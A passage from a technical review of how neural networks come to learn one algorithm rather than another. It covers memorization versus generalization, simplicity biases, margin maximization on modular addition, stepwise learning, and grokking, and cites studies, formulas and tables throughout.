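N is the number of training steps, and L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing strategies on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are the complexities of the two strategies, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each strategy needs and taking the smallest file size they could achieve. A memorizing strategy has to store every urn, so K_M grows with the number of urns.

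Early in training N is small, so the second term dominates and the network generalizes. The memorizing strategy has a lower loss on the training tasks, so the first term grows with training and eventually outweighs the second. The two strategies have equal shares when η is zero, and memorizing has a share of 88% when η is 2. The formula models training as statistical inference that starts with a preference for simple hypotheses and gives it up as evidence accumulates.

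Setting η to zero gives the step at which the network switches from generalizing to memorizing:

N\* = [ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β) ÷ (γ·(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio in the brackets makes the switch come four times later. Adding tasks increases the complexity gap and reduces the loss gap, so N\* should grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn experiments. The predicted times matched the observed ones well except for the last two, where the networks switched later than predicted.

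The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using some combinations of training step and number of tasks from eleven runs, then predicted the networks' outputs on other combinations. They describe the match as almost perfect in both cases. Across 72 sets of conditions with different network widths, sequence lengths and problem sizes, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance on the straight-line task and matched the network 92% of the time on classification. On the urn task, the average rank correlation was 0.97. These averages appear to include the combinations used for fitting, so they may slightly overstate the accuracy on new ones.

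The formula does not identify which circuits carry out the strategies, and it covers only two strategies, tested on sequences from the training tasks. The paper also describes compressed file size as a crude substitute for how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. In the fits, β fell as the networks became wider, which suggests that complexity counts less against a strategy in a larger network.

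### A race and a limit on memory

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to the Markov chains to find out which circuits carry out the strategies and what determines which strategy the network uses. Inference from pairs relies on an induction head. Retrieval from pairs uses a different circuit, which encodes each neighboring pair, averages the codes over the whole sequence and uses the average to recall the right probabilities. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

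Gibson and colleagues found one threshold at about 94 chains and estimated another at about 7,000. Networks trained on fewer chains than the first threshold memorize them and never form the induction head. Between the two thresholds, networks first generalize to new chains and later memorize the training chains. Above the second, the researchers expect networks to generalize indefinitely.

They explain the lower threshold by a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of a generalizing and a memorizing circuit:

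prediction = ϑ × generalizing prediction + (1 − ϑ) × memorizing prediction

Training increases ϑ when the generalizing circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the memorizing circuit does. The gradients for the two circuits' weights are proportional to ϑ and 1 − ϑ, so whichever circuit is ahead learns faster. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome even if the other circuit would eventually have done better. More chains slow memorization but do not delay the induction head, so the generalizing circuit wins above the threshold number of chains.

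Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing the network's architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Helping memorization, by giving a later layer the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold. The theory predicted the direction of both changes but not their size.

Gibson and colleagues also derived how long the induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer. Two attention strengths grow at a steady rate until the loss suddenly drops, and the time before the drop is proportional to N/log N, where N is now the sequence length. Going from 256 to 512 states should therefore make this time about 1.8 times as long. The prediction held in a more ordinary transformer that was also trained only on the last state of each sequence. A related formula held when training covered every position,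 but only with plain gradient descent and a simple way of encoding positions.

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. The time between generalizing and memorizing grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − number of chains)², and extrapolating the share of chains that networks memorized gave a limit of about 5,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to the network's capacity to store and recall chains. Networks in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, kept drifting slowly toward memorizing even with very many tasks. The two studies used different tasks, and no finite run can show that a network will generalize forever.

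| Study | What the researchers fitted | What they predicted under new conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Nothing (they chose the constants by hand) | Identical drawings make in-context learning last | Right direction |
| Park and colleagues | Weights for every training step and number of chains | Performance on new chains | Curves follow the rise and fall |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Three numbers per set of conditions | Outputs at other training steps and numbers of tasks, and the time of the switch | 92% agreement on classification, 97% of variance on straight lines |
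| Gibson and colleagues | The two thresholds | Shifts in the lower threshold, and the effect of sequence length on waiting time | Right direction for the shifts; waiting times matched only in some training set-ups |

### Identical settings and different seeds

All four studies predict how the winning strategy changes with the data or the length of training, but none predicts which strategy each of two runs with identical settings will end up with.

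In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, changing the initial weights shifted the timing of in-context learning, but every run they report followed the same general course, so there was little variation to predict apart from timing. They also identified three first-layer heads that carried out in-context learning in one run, disabled them and trained again from the same initial weights. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later, so it did not depend on those heads having favorable initial weights.

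Wurgaft and colleagues' formula takes only the training step and the task's properties as inputs, so it gives the same forecast for every seed. A forecast of 50% means that a single network mixes the two strategies equally, not that half the runs memorize and half generalize. Park and colleagues' weights can describe differences between finished runs, but only after someone has fitted them to each run.

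Gibson and colleagues trained networks from 64 seeds on the same distribution of tasks with 94 chains, right at the lower threshold. Some networks formed the induction head quickly, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. In a separate comparison of 16 seeds, the threshold varied between seeds, and the researchers aligned the curves before plotting them together. They give no rule for calculating a seed's threshold from its initial weights.

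Their account of the race suggests that if an early lead decides the outcome, the starting values of the two attention strengths behind the induction head might help predict it. Initial strengths did so for the competing induction circuits that Musat and colleagues studied. A forecaster could measure both strengths in each of the 64 networks before training, along with how well each network already distinguishes the chains, and test whether these measurements predict which networks generalize.

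## What implicit regularization and simplicity bias predict

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted when a network would switch from generalizing to memorizing by weighing how well each strategy fits the data against its complexity, which they measured by the size of a compressed file. Other researchers measure simplicity by the size of the weights, the number of active units, or the number of weight settings that compute the same function. The choice of measure can change the prediction, because on modular addition two of these measures favor opposite solutions.

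### Four meanings of simplicity

The norm of a network is the overall size of its weights, usually measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. By this measure, a solution is simple if small weights are enough to give the right answers much higher scores than the wrong ones.

Simplicity can also mean that few parts of a network are active, such as neurons, attention heads or independent directions in a layer. (The number of independent directions in a table of weights is its rank.)

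Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a function down. The rule for addition modulo 59 fits in a line of code, while a table of 3,481 unrelated answers takes about 20,500 bits.

Volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function.

| Measure | What counts as simple | What it would select on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Clear answers from small weights | Waves of every frequency, in a network with one hidden layer |
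| Active parts | Few neurons, heads or directions in use | As few frequencies as the task allows |
| Description length | A function that takes few bits to write down | The addition rule rather than a memorized table, with any frequencies |
| Volume | A function that many weight settings compute | Whatever random weights that fit the data compute most often |

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which two notions of simplicity conflicted. One input coordinate separated two classes with a single cut. Along another coordinate, the classes formed three bands, so separating them took two cuts, but the gap between them was wider. The networks relied on the coordinate that needed only one cut.

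Description length can be used to predict how the amount of data affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as two-part compression, which minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given that rule. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and gets 90% of yes-or-no labels right, while the full rule takes 600 bits and gets them all right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the full rule gives a shorter total description after about 1,070 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that as the amount of data grew, networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as an optimal compressor. Like Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, this theory does not account for the seed.

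### Why a large margin favors waves

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) used the norm to explain why networks learn waves for modular addition when other solutions exist. For each pair of inputs, they subtracted the highest score among the wrong answers from the right answer's score. A network's margin is the smallest of these differences over all p² pairs.

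In their networks, a neuron has one list of incoming weights for each input, u and v, and a list of outgoing weights, w. It adds (u_a + v_b)² · w_c to the score of answer c. Doubling every weight therefore multiplies every score by eight, so the margins of two networks are comparable only if their weights have the same overall size. Morwani and colleagues measured size by the L₂,₃ norm:

size = (sum over neurons of length³)^(1/3)

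A neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The L₂,₃ norm uses the cubes of these lengths, and a neuron's contribution to the scores also grows as the cube of its length. Two identical neurons of length 0.79 can replace one of length 1, because each contributes half as much to the scores. The sum of the cubes is still 1, but the sum of the squares rises to 1.26. With these squared activations, ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squares, would thus favor putting the work into a single large neuron, while spreading it across several neurons need not increase the L₂,₃ norm.

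Their theorem covers the full table for any prime p above 2 and networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. At size 1, the largest possible margin is

γ\* = √(2/27) ÷ (√p · (p − 1))

In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron carries a single frequency, with the same magnitude in all three lists and an outgoing phase equal to the sum of its two incoming phases. Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one of the network's neurons.

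Each neuron has a single frequency because splitting its weight between frequencies would reduce its contribution to the lead. If the phases are aligned, that contribution, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, is a sum over frequencies of the product of three magnitudes. The sum of the squared magnitudes can't exceed a fixed total. If a neuron divides that total equally between two frequencies, each product falls to 0.35 of its full value, and together they give 0.71 instead of 1. He et al. found a product of the same form, a²·b, in their equations for the growth of waves. The product form therefore makes one wave outgrow the rest early in training and also makes single-frequency neurons optimal at the end.

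Any mixture of frequencies gives the same average lead, so the average does not explain why every frequency appears. The margin depends on the smallest lead, which is largest when all the wrong answers have equal scores. The table shows this for p = 11, using Clock scores and dividing a total strength of 1 equally among the circles.

| Frequencies | Average lead over the wrong answers | Smallest lead |
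|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Any four | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| All five | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that gets every answer right without distinct waves. It uses two neurons for each pair of inputs, or 10,082 neurons for p = 71, and those two neurons respond only to that pair. Even with its weights scaled in the best way, its margin is only about a sixth of the largest possible margin at the same size.

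The theorem identifies the best network but doesn't show that training reaches it. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that if the training loss includes a penalty on the norm, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent could still settle on a different network, so Morwani and colleagues tested this by training a network with 500 neurons on the full table for p = 71. They trained it for 40,000 steps and doubled the step size ten times because the gradient becomes so small. With squared activations and the L₂,₃ penalty, the network approached the predicted margin. Almost every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 35 frequencies.

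He and colleagues criticize this penalty as non-standard. The criticism applies to networks with squared activations, but not to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Doubling all the weights of such a ReLU network multiplies its scores by four, so the norm that grows at the same rate is the ordinary sum of squares. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights and got similar results. The strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a neuron's incoming weights, and the neurons again covered the frequencies almost evenly.

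### Why some networks keep only a few frequencies

Ding and colleagues' networks kept only three to five of their 29 frequencies. This does not contradict the theorem, because those networks had two hidden layers and a learned embedding and were trained with strong weight decay on only 80% of the table.

The number of layers alone could explain much of the difference. The scores of these networks depend on four layers of weights multiplied together, counting the embedding and the output layer, so doubling every weight multiplies the scores by sixteen. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose n circles share a total strength S equally, and each has its own weights in every layer. Each circle's weights must scale as (S/n)^(1/4), so the sum of squares over all the circles is proportional to n · (S/n)^(1/2), or √(nS), which increases with n. In a ReLU network with one hidden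 layer and no embedding, the same calculation gives a sum proportional to S, regardless of n.

For p = 59, the next table combines these formulas with the strength that makes the right answer 100 times as probable as the best wrong answer. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Frequencies | Cost with one hidden layer (S) | Cost with two hidden layers and an embedding (√(nS)) |
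|---|---|---|
| 1 | 813 | 29 |
| 1 and 9 | 27 | 7 |
| 1, 9 and 15 | 12 | 6 |
| All 29 | 4.5 | 11 |

With one hidden layer, the solution with the smallest weights uses every frequency. In the deeper network, three well-chosen circles need about half as much total weight as all 29, because the extra circles add more weight than the larger margin saves. A preference for small weights can therefore favor every frequency in one architecture and only a few in another. Circles in a real network share neurons, so this calculation is only a rough guide. An experiment could test this prediction by adding or removing layers, keeping everything else the same, and counting the surviving frequencies.

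### Learning in steps from small weights

When the initial weights are very small, gradient descent often learns one part of a solution at a time, with long pauses in between. A two-input linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, shows why.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the right outputs are 3 times the first input and 1 times the second. The network multiplies each input by a weight a and then by a weight b. For an input whose correct multiplier is s, gradient descent with very small steps gives

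da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b are both near zero, both slopes are near zero too, although the loss is high. Such a point is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions, so training leaves it slowly at first and then quickly. The product ab, which is what the network has learned, grows along an S-shaped curve. If all four weights start at 0.001, training goes as follows.

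| Training time | Multiplier for the first input (target 3) | Multiplier for the second input (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Around time 4, the network has learned the first multiplier completely and almost nothing of the second. It is then close to another saddle, where its rank is one and the loss is about 0.5. Researchers use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for training that moves between saddles in this way. Kunin and colleagues give formulas for linear networks that predict the loss on each plateau and the time of each drop. In this example, the formulas predict plateaus at 5 and 0.5 and drops at ln(1/α)/s, where α is the initial size of the weights. The predicted times are 2.3 and 6.9, close to those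 in the table. The general formula remains a conjecture, though their experiments support it.

The same expression shows when the initial weights can change the order. For the input with multiplier 1 to be learned before the one with multiplier 3, its weights would have to start at 0.1, a hundred times as large as the others. If the multipliers were 1.05 and 1 instead, a start 39% larger would be enough. When two features differ greatly in strength, we can predict from the data alone which one the network learns first, and the seed matters only when the strengths are close.

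Kunin and colleagues recently extended the analysis of stepwise learning to a simplified transformer, which has attention but no nonlinear functions and learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. The first attention head to become active learns the direction in which the inputs vary most, and the next head learns the next most variable direction. The minimum waiting time for a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so halving the variance quadruples it.

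*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes a single framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few hidden units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that scan the input) or attention heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how training leaves the initial saddle in deep ReLU networks. In the best escape direction, the weight matrix of each deeper layer has one dominant singular value. In layer ℓ, it is larger than any other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 in the sixteenth layer.

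A network that learns in steps can also become simpler during training. Kunin and colleagues studied networks in which each input has its own pair of weights. This is the one case where they proved that their theory matches gradient descent as the initial weights shrink to zero. If such a network first learns a multiplier with the wrong sign, the multiplier has to return almost to zero before it can change sign, so a feature can switch off again.

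These theories also predict little about the final network if training continues until the network has learned every feature. The linear network above always ends with multipliers of 3 and 1. The final network is low-rank only if training stops early, the first few features already solve the task, or something such as weight decay keeps the other features from growing.

### Counting weight settings

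The volume account is meant to predict the outcome of training without following the training itself. In its simplest form, the idea is that networks learn simple functions because more weight settings compute simple functions than complex ones.

For a single unit with two inputs, each −1 or +1, we can calculate exactly how likely random weights are to produce each function. The unit answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. If the weights w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, there is a 65% chance that the unit's answer is constant or depends on only one input. Six functions fit this description, each with a probability of 10.8%. Eight others, such as AND and OR, have a probability of 4.4% each, and no weights produce XOR.

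Suppose the training examples label (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) as yes and (−1, −1) as no. Two functions fit these examples, one that copies the first input and one that computes OR. Of the random weight settings that fit, 71% copy the first input and 29% compute OR, so the volume account predicts that about 71% of runs will learn to copy the first input.

Larger networks show a similar pattern. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the more probable functions tend to be simple by measures such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when later parts of a string of answers repeat earlier ones.

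In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether these probabilities also predict the results of training. (SGD is gradient descent on random batches.) For several architectures and datasets, they trained networks many times and recorded how often training produced each function, identifying functions by their answers on test examples. They compared this frequency with an estimate of the probability that random weights compute the same function, given that the weights fit the training examples. Random weights almost never fit a real training set, so the researchers used an approximation based on very wide networks. The two probabilities correlated strongly. They concluded that the relation between weights and functions accounts for most of the preference for simple functions, and the training method for smaller differences.

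Those smaller differences may be what someone comparing two runs wants to predict. A strong correlation across functions whose probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude can hide large errors in any one probability. If the volume account predicts that two algorithms are equally likely, but training produces one of them 90% of the time, the predicted probabilities are off by factors of 1.8 and 5. Errors of that size would barely show on a plot spanning twenty powers of ten.

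Volume also depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. By slightly enlarging the initial weights of one layer, Gatmiry and colleagues could control which sorting solution their networks learned. Volume could explain this only if the relative volumes of the two solutions changed just as sharply, and nobody has estimated those volumes.

The strongest objection comes from networks that differ only in their learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. In one experiment on addition modulo 31 in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with ordinary gradients generalized. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own, fitted the training examples but stayed near zero accuracy on the rest for 15,000 passes through the data. Networks trained on only the sign of each gradient component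 did the same. All the networks had the same architecture, training examples and distribution of initial weights, so the volumes were also the same. Mingard and colleagues made their claim about SGD and its close relatives, which excludes feedback alignment, but the networks trained on signs show that even a modest change to the gradient can matter.

### What a bias cannot choose between

Two limits apply to any attempt to predict an algorithm from simplicity alone.

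One limitation concerns symmetric copies. If relabelling the numbers turns solution A into solution B, and a bias gives both the same score, the bias can't determine which one training finds. With p = 59, for example, the possible sets of four frequencies fall into families of 29 copies. Even a perfect measure of simplicity could identify only the right family, leaving a 1 in 29 chance of guessing the exact set. Volume has the same limitation, because relabelling turns the weight settings for one copy into equally probable weight settings for another. Only something that breaks the symmetry, such as the initial weights or the held-back examples, can improve the guess.

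The other limit is that a simplicity measure based only on the function has the same value for any two algorithms that compute that function. Clock and Pizza both give the right sum for every pair, apart from any ties, so their answers have the same description length. They also have the same volume if researchers count all the weights that produce those answers together.

One way around this second limit is to use the norm, which is a penalty on weights and so can differ between two networks with identical answers. Researchers can also define the function by its exact scores, which differ between Clock and Pizza, or estimate a separate volume for each algorithm, which would first require a reliable way to classify randomly drawn networks by algorithm. For sorting networks, a penalty on functions could in principle distinguish the two solutions, because they give different answers on long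 lists. But simplicity would then be a poor guide to quality, since the networks that relied on fewer layers did worse on those lists.

Defenders of simplicity bias can reply that a forecast doesn't have to name the outcome of each run to be useful. If two algorithms differ in cost, a bias may predict what share of runs will learn each one. The number of symmetric copies matters here as well. If training is equally likely to reach any weight setting that solves the task, then

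share of algorithm A = n_A·v_A ÷ (n_A·v_A + n_B·v_B)

where n is the number of copies of an algorithm and v is the volume of each copy. With p = 59, there are 29 single frequencies and 406 pairs. If single frequencies had twice the volume per copy, pairs would still make up 87.5% of the total. So an algorithm can be common because it has many equivalent versions, even if each one is individually less probable.

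This reply fits some of the evidence. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks went from using two stages to using one as their embeddings grew. A trade-off between what a second stage requires and the capacity of the first would produce this change, but nobody calculated that trade-off beforehand, so this explanation came after the fact. Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to a forecast, but their formula gives the mixture of strategies within one network, not the share of runs that reach each strategy.

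Even a perfect forecast of the share of networks of each type would give only the base rate for an individual run. With embeddings of 60 to 62 dimensions, about half the sorting networks were of each type, so a prediction for an individual run based on that forecast would be right about half the time.

### Changing the learning rule

One way to study implicit regularization is to change the learning rule while keeping the data and initial weights the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* does this for networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on 60% of the table for p = 31. The baseline is Adam with weight decay. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The paper compares this baseline with eight other optimizers and with deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output toward the right answer and each layer learns from the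 resulting change in its activity.

They also designed a rule called credit equalization. A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient on its incoming weights. Before each step, they rescaled these gradients in the first hidden layer so that all the neurons had equal credit, without changing the direction of any gradient.

To measure how widely a network spreads its work, they took the length a of each neuron's list of outgoing weights and calculated

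participation = (sum of a)² ÷ (n × sum of a²)

for the n neurons in a layer. It is 1 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1/n if only one has any. The main comparisons used three seeds per rule.

| Learning rule | Participation in the first hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Adam (reference) | 0.60 |
| LARS, RMSProp, LAMB, Adafactor, Lion, Muon and Shampoo | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| Deep feedback control | 0.92 |
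| Nero, which rescales the gradient of each neuron separately | 0.99 |
| Adam with full credit equalization | 0.99 |

With the reference rule, the layer had an effective size of 154 neurons, and about 84 of the 256 were nearly unused. Equalization raised the effective size to 254, while average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The seed had little influence on participation. In a repeat with five seeds, participation averaged 0.606 (standard deviation 0.019) with the reference rule and 0.993 (standard deviation 0.001) with equalization. Someone who knew only the learning rule could therefore predict the layer's effective size well.

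The cause is the balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. The reference rule adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales the step. If a neuron's gradient is small, the decay makes up most of the total. Adam still takes a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks the weights. The experimenters tested this by rescaling the gradient and the decay separately.

| What they rescaled for each neuron | Participation |
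|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 |
| The gradient | 0.99 |
| The weight decay | 0.99 |
| Both, keeping their ratio | 0.57 |

Norm and margin cannot explain the difference between the concentrated and the distributed networks. Over four seeds, the average norm was 26.1 for the reference networks and 26.7 for the equalized ones. The margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, averaged 5.0 and 5.2 respectively over the training examples. So two networks can be almost equally simple by these measures even though one uses far more neurons.

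The experimenters conclude that all the rules that generalized produced the same algorithm. They fitted the Clock formula to the reference and equalized networks' scores on the training pairs, and in both cases the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly. Adding terms for Pizza hardly improved the fit. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every rule, compared with the 0.6 boundary that Zhong and colleagues used for Pizza. The scores of networks trained with different rules were also about as similar as those of networks that differed only in their seeds.

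The evidence that the networks don't use Pizza is stronger than the evidence that they are otherwise identical. The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variation in the reference networks' scores and 42% in the equalized ones, compared with 90% under deep feedback control. The unexplained variation differed from seed to seed, with a correlation of just 0.235 between reference networks, so it gave little sign of a second shared algorithm. The rules also changed how many frequencies the networks needed. To recover 95% of its accuracy, the reference network needed 6.7 of its 15 frequencies on average, and the network trained with deep feedback control needed 9.3.

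The number of neurons in use can also change after a network has learned the task. Switching reference networks to credit equalization after 20,000 passes raised participation from 0.61 to 0.99 within 5,000 more passes, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching in the other direction lowered participation from 0.99 to 0.72 over 30,000 passes, and it was still falling at the end.

How evenly a network spreads its work across neurons affects how quickly it learns a new task. Networks trained with the reference rule learned subtraction after 640 further passes on average, while equalized networks took 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 for new networks. Much of the advantage came from the nearly unused neurons. Removing them from the concentrated networks did not affect accuracy on addition, but it increased the time needed to learn subtraction to about 1,200 passes.

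## What grokking and phase transitions explain about selection

The networks that distributed their computation differently under different learning rules had all learned to add, but training on part of an addition table can also produce a network that only memorizes those sums instead of learning a rule that covers the missing entries. Grokking is a phase transition from memorization to the rule during training. Other phase transitions appear when researchers vary a setting, such as the width of the network. Only this second kind involves a direct comparison between finished runs, so the two kinds need separate explanations.

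### Why memorizing gets more expensive

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the two forces that act on a network after it has fitted its training examples. The loss keeps falling as the scores of the right answers rise, which favors larger weights, while weight decay favors smaller ones:

total loss = average loss on the training examples + (λ/2) × norm²

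A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training examples, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking then requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn.

The difference in efficiency depends on the amount of data. A circuit that adds correctly already gives the right answer to a new training example, so it doesn't need a larger norm. A memorizing circuit has to store the new example, so it needs a larger norm to reach the same scores. Varma and colleagues therefore expect a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

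To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a generalizing circuit needs a norm of 20 and a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 20 × √(D/1,000), where D is the number of training examples.

| Training examples | Norm for memorizing | Norm for generalizing | Weight penalty for memorizing, relative to generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 4 |

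Weight decay favors memorizing below 1,000 examples and generalizing above. Doubling λ doubles both penalties, so it leaves the critical size unchanged.

To test whether these conditions are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables whose outputs are added together. Both give the right answers on training examples, but the memorizing table gives confident wrong answers on test examples. Training adjusts only the strength of each table. When the generalizing table needed smaller weights to produce the same output but was slower to strengthen, it didn't grow much until about step 2,500, and the test loss fell late. When it needed larger weights, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss. Because the researchers built both tables by hand, the simulation can't show that real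 networks contain two such circuits.

### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums.

The first prediction in "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" is that only memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. To measure memorizing alone, the researchers trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. To measure generalizing alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logit norm came from the kind of waves used for addition. The memorizing networks needed larger parameter norms to produce the same logits when they had more examples to store, but the generalizing networks did not.

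Two more of the theory's predictions concern "ungrokking". If a network that has learned to add continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should stop generalizing. Test accuracy should fall abruptly below some dataset size, and the final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Both predictions held. Networks trained on the full addition table and then on a small part of it went from near-perfect to near-zero test accuracy once that part was small enough, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This is strong evidence for the theory, because if generalization merely arrived late, there would be no reason to expect a network to lose it again.

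The last prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, since weight decay might instead favor using only one circuit. Which of these it favors can depend on how a circuit's output grows with its norm. Suppose that two equally efficient circuits with separate weights must together produce an output of 1, and that a circuit's output grows as the κ-th power of its norm, as it would with κ layers of weights. If one circuit produces the whole output, its squared norm is 1. If each produces half, each has a squared norm of 0.5^(2/κ). The total is then 0.5 with one layer, so weight decay favors sharing, but 1.41 with four layers, so it favors a single circuit. The initial weights might determine which one.

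The experiment used ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least six of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking. One ended at 83% test accuracy. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully. A transformer multiplies more than two layers of weights together, so the simple calculation would have predicted that a single circuit wins. Either circuits in real networks share weights in ways that the calculation leaves out, or those six runs were still changing.

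The theory depends on weight decay, but grokking also occurs without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias, which adds to the effect of weight decay. They do not explain why the time to generalize rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. The theory is therefore much better at predicting whether a network will eventually generalize than at predicting when.

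### Sparse and dense subnetworks

The total norm doesn't show which neurons belong to which circuit. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) separates the circuits on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of three of them. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has to learn from 1,000 examples which three matter.

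At intervals during training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the transition, a large part of the network had to remain. As test accuracy jumped, the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude. By the end, three runs needed six neurons and two needed eight.

Merrill and colleagues then followed these few neurons back through training. Their average norm was about the same as the other neurons' until slightly before the transition, when it began to grow rapidly while the others' slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew a little and then shrank. Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth causes the transition, but their evidence is that the two happen together. They did not enlarge or shrink the few neurons to see whether the timing of the transition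 changed.

The final neuron counts suggest that training may also select between generalizing solutions. A network can solve the task with eight neurons, each detecting one of the eight combinations of three signs, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a variant that needs only six. They suspect that their networks implement versions of these two designs. Four neurons are also enough to solve the task, but none of the five runs found a four-neuron solution.

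Fewer neurons don't necessarily mean smaller weights. If every correct answer must have the same margin over the alternatives, the squared weights of the four-neuron design sum to at least 18, while those of an eight-neuron network with well-chosen thresholds can sum to 16. Weight decay therefore gives no reason to expect the design with the fewest neurons. Five runs are too few to estimate how often each neuron count occurs. Each seed also changed the training examples, so differences in the initial weights may not explain why some runs ended with six neurons and others with eight.

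The dense network also did more than memorize. In a separate experiment with transformers, Merrill and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out sums before grokking matched the share of those sums that a network could answer by swapping the two inputs and recalling the result. In division, where the order matters, held-out accuracy stayed near zero until grokking.

### From nearly fixed to learned features

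Another explanation of grokking, which He and colleagues attribute to Kumar and colleagues (2024) and several other groups, is that training shifts from lazy to rich. In lazy training, the weights move so little relative to their size that each neuron responds to the inputs almost as it did at the start. The network fits the examples mainly by recombining these nearly fixed responses, or features. In rich training, the features change. If the features barely change during memorization, the choice between frequencies has to come later.

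Work since 2025 has divided this process more finely. Tian's three-stage theory places feature learning after the lazy stage. He et al. also find three stages, but in their account selection starts during memorization. Their grokking run with p = 23 used 75% of the table and a weight decay of 2.0. They tracked how strongly each neuron concentrated on one frequency, how well its phases aligned, and how large the weights were.

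| Stage | Main force | Inside each neuron | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Fitting the examples | All frequencies grow, at unequal rates | The network fits the training sums, but the test loss stays high |
| First stage of generalization | Fitting and weight decay together | The leading frequency grows and weight decay shrinks the rest | The test loss drops sharply |
| Second stage, from about step 10,000 | Weight decay | Weight decay refines the remaining pattern | Test accuracy rises slowly toward 100% |

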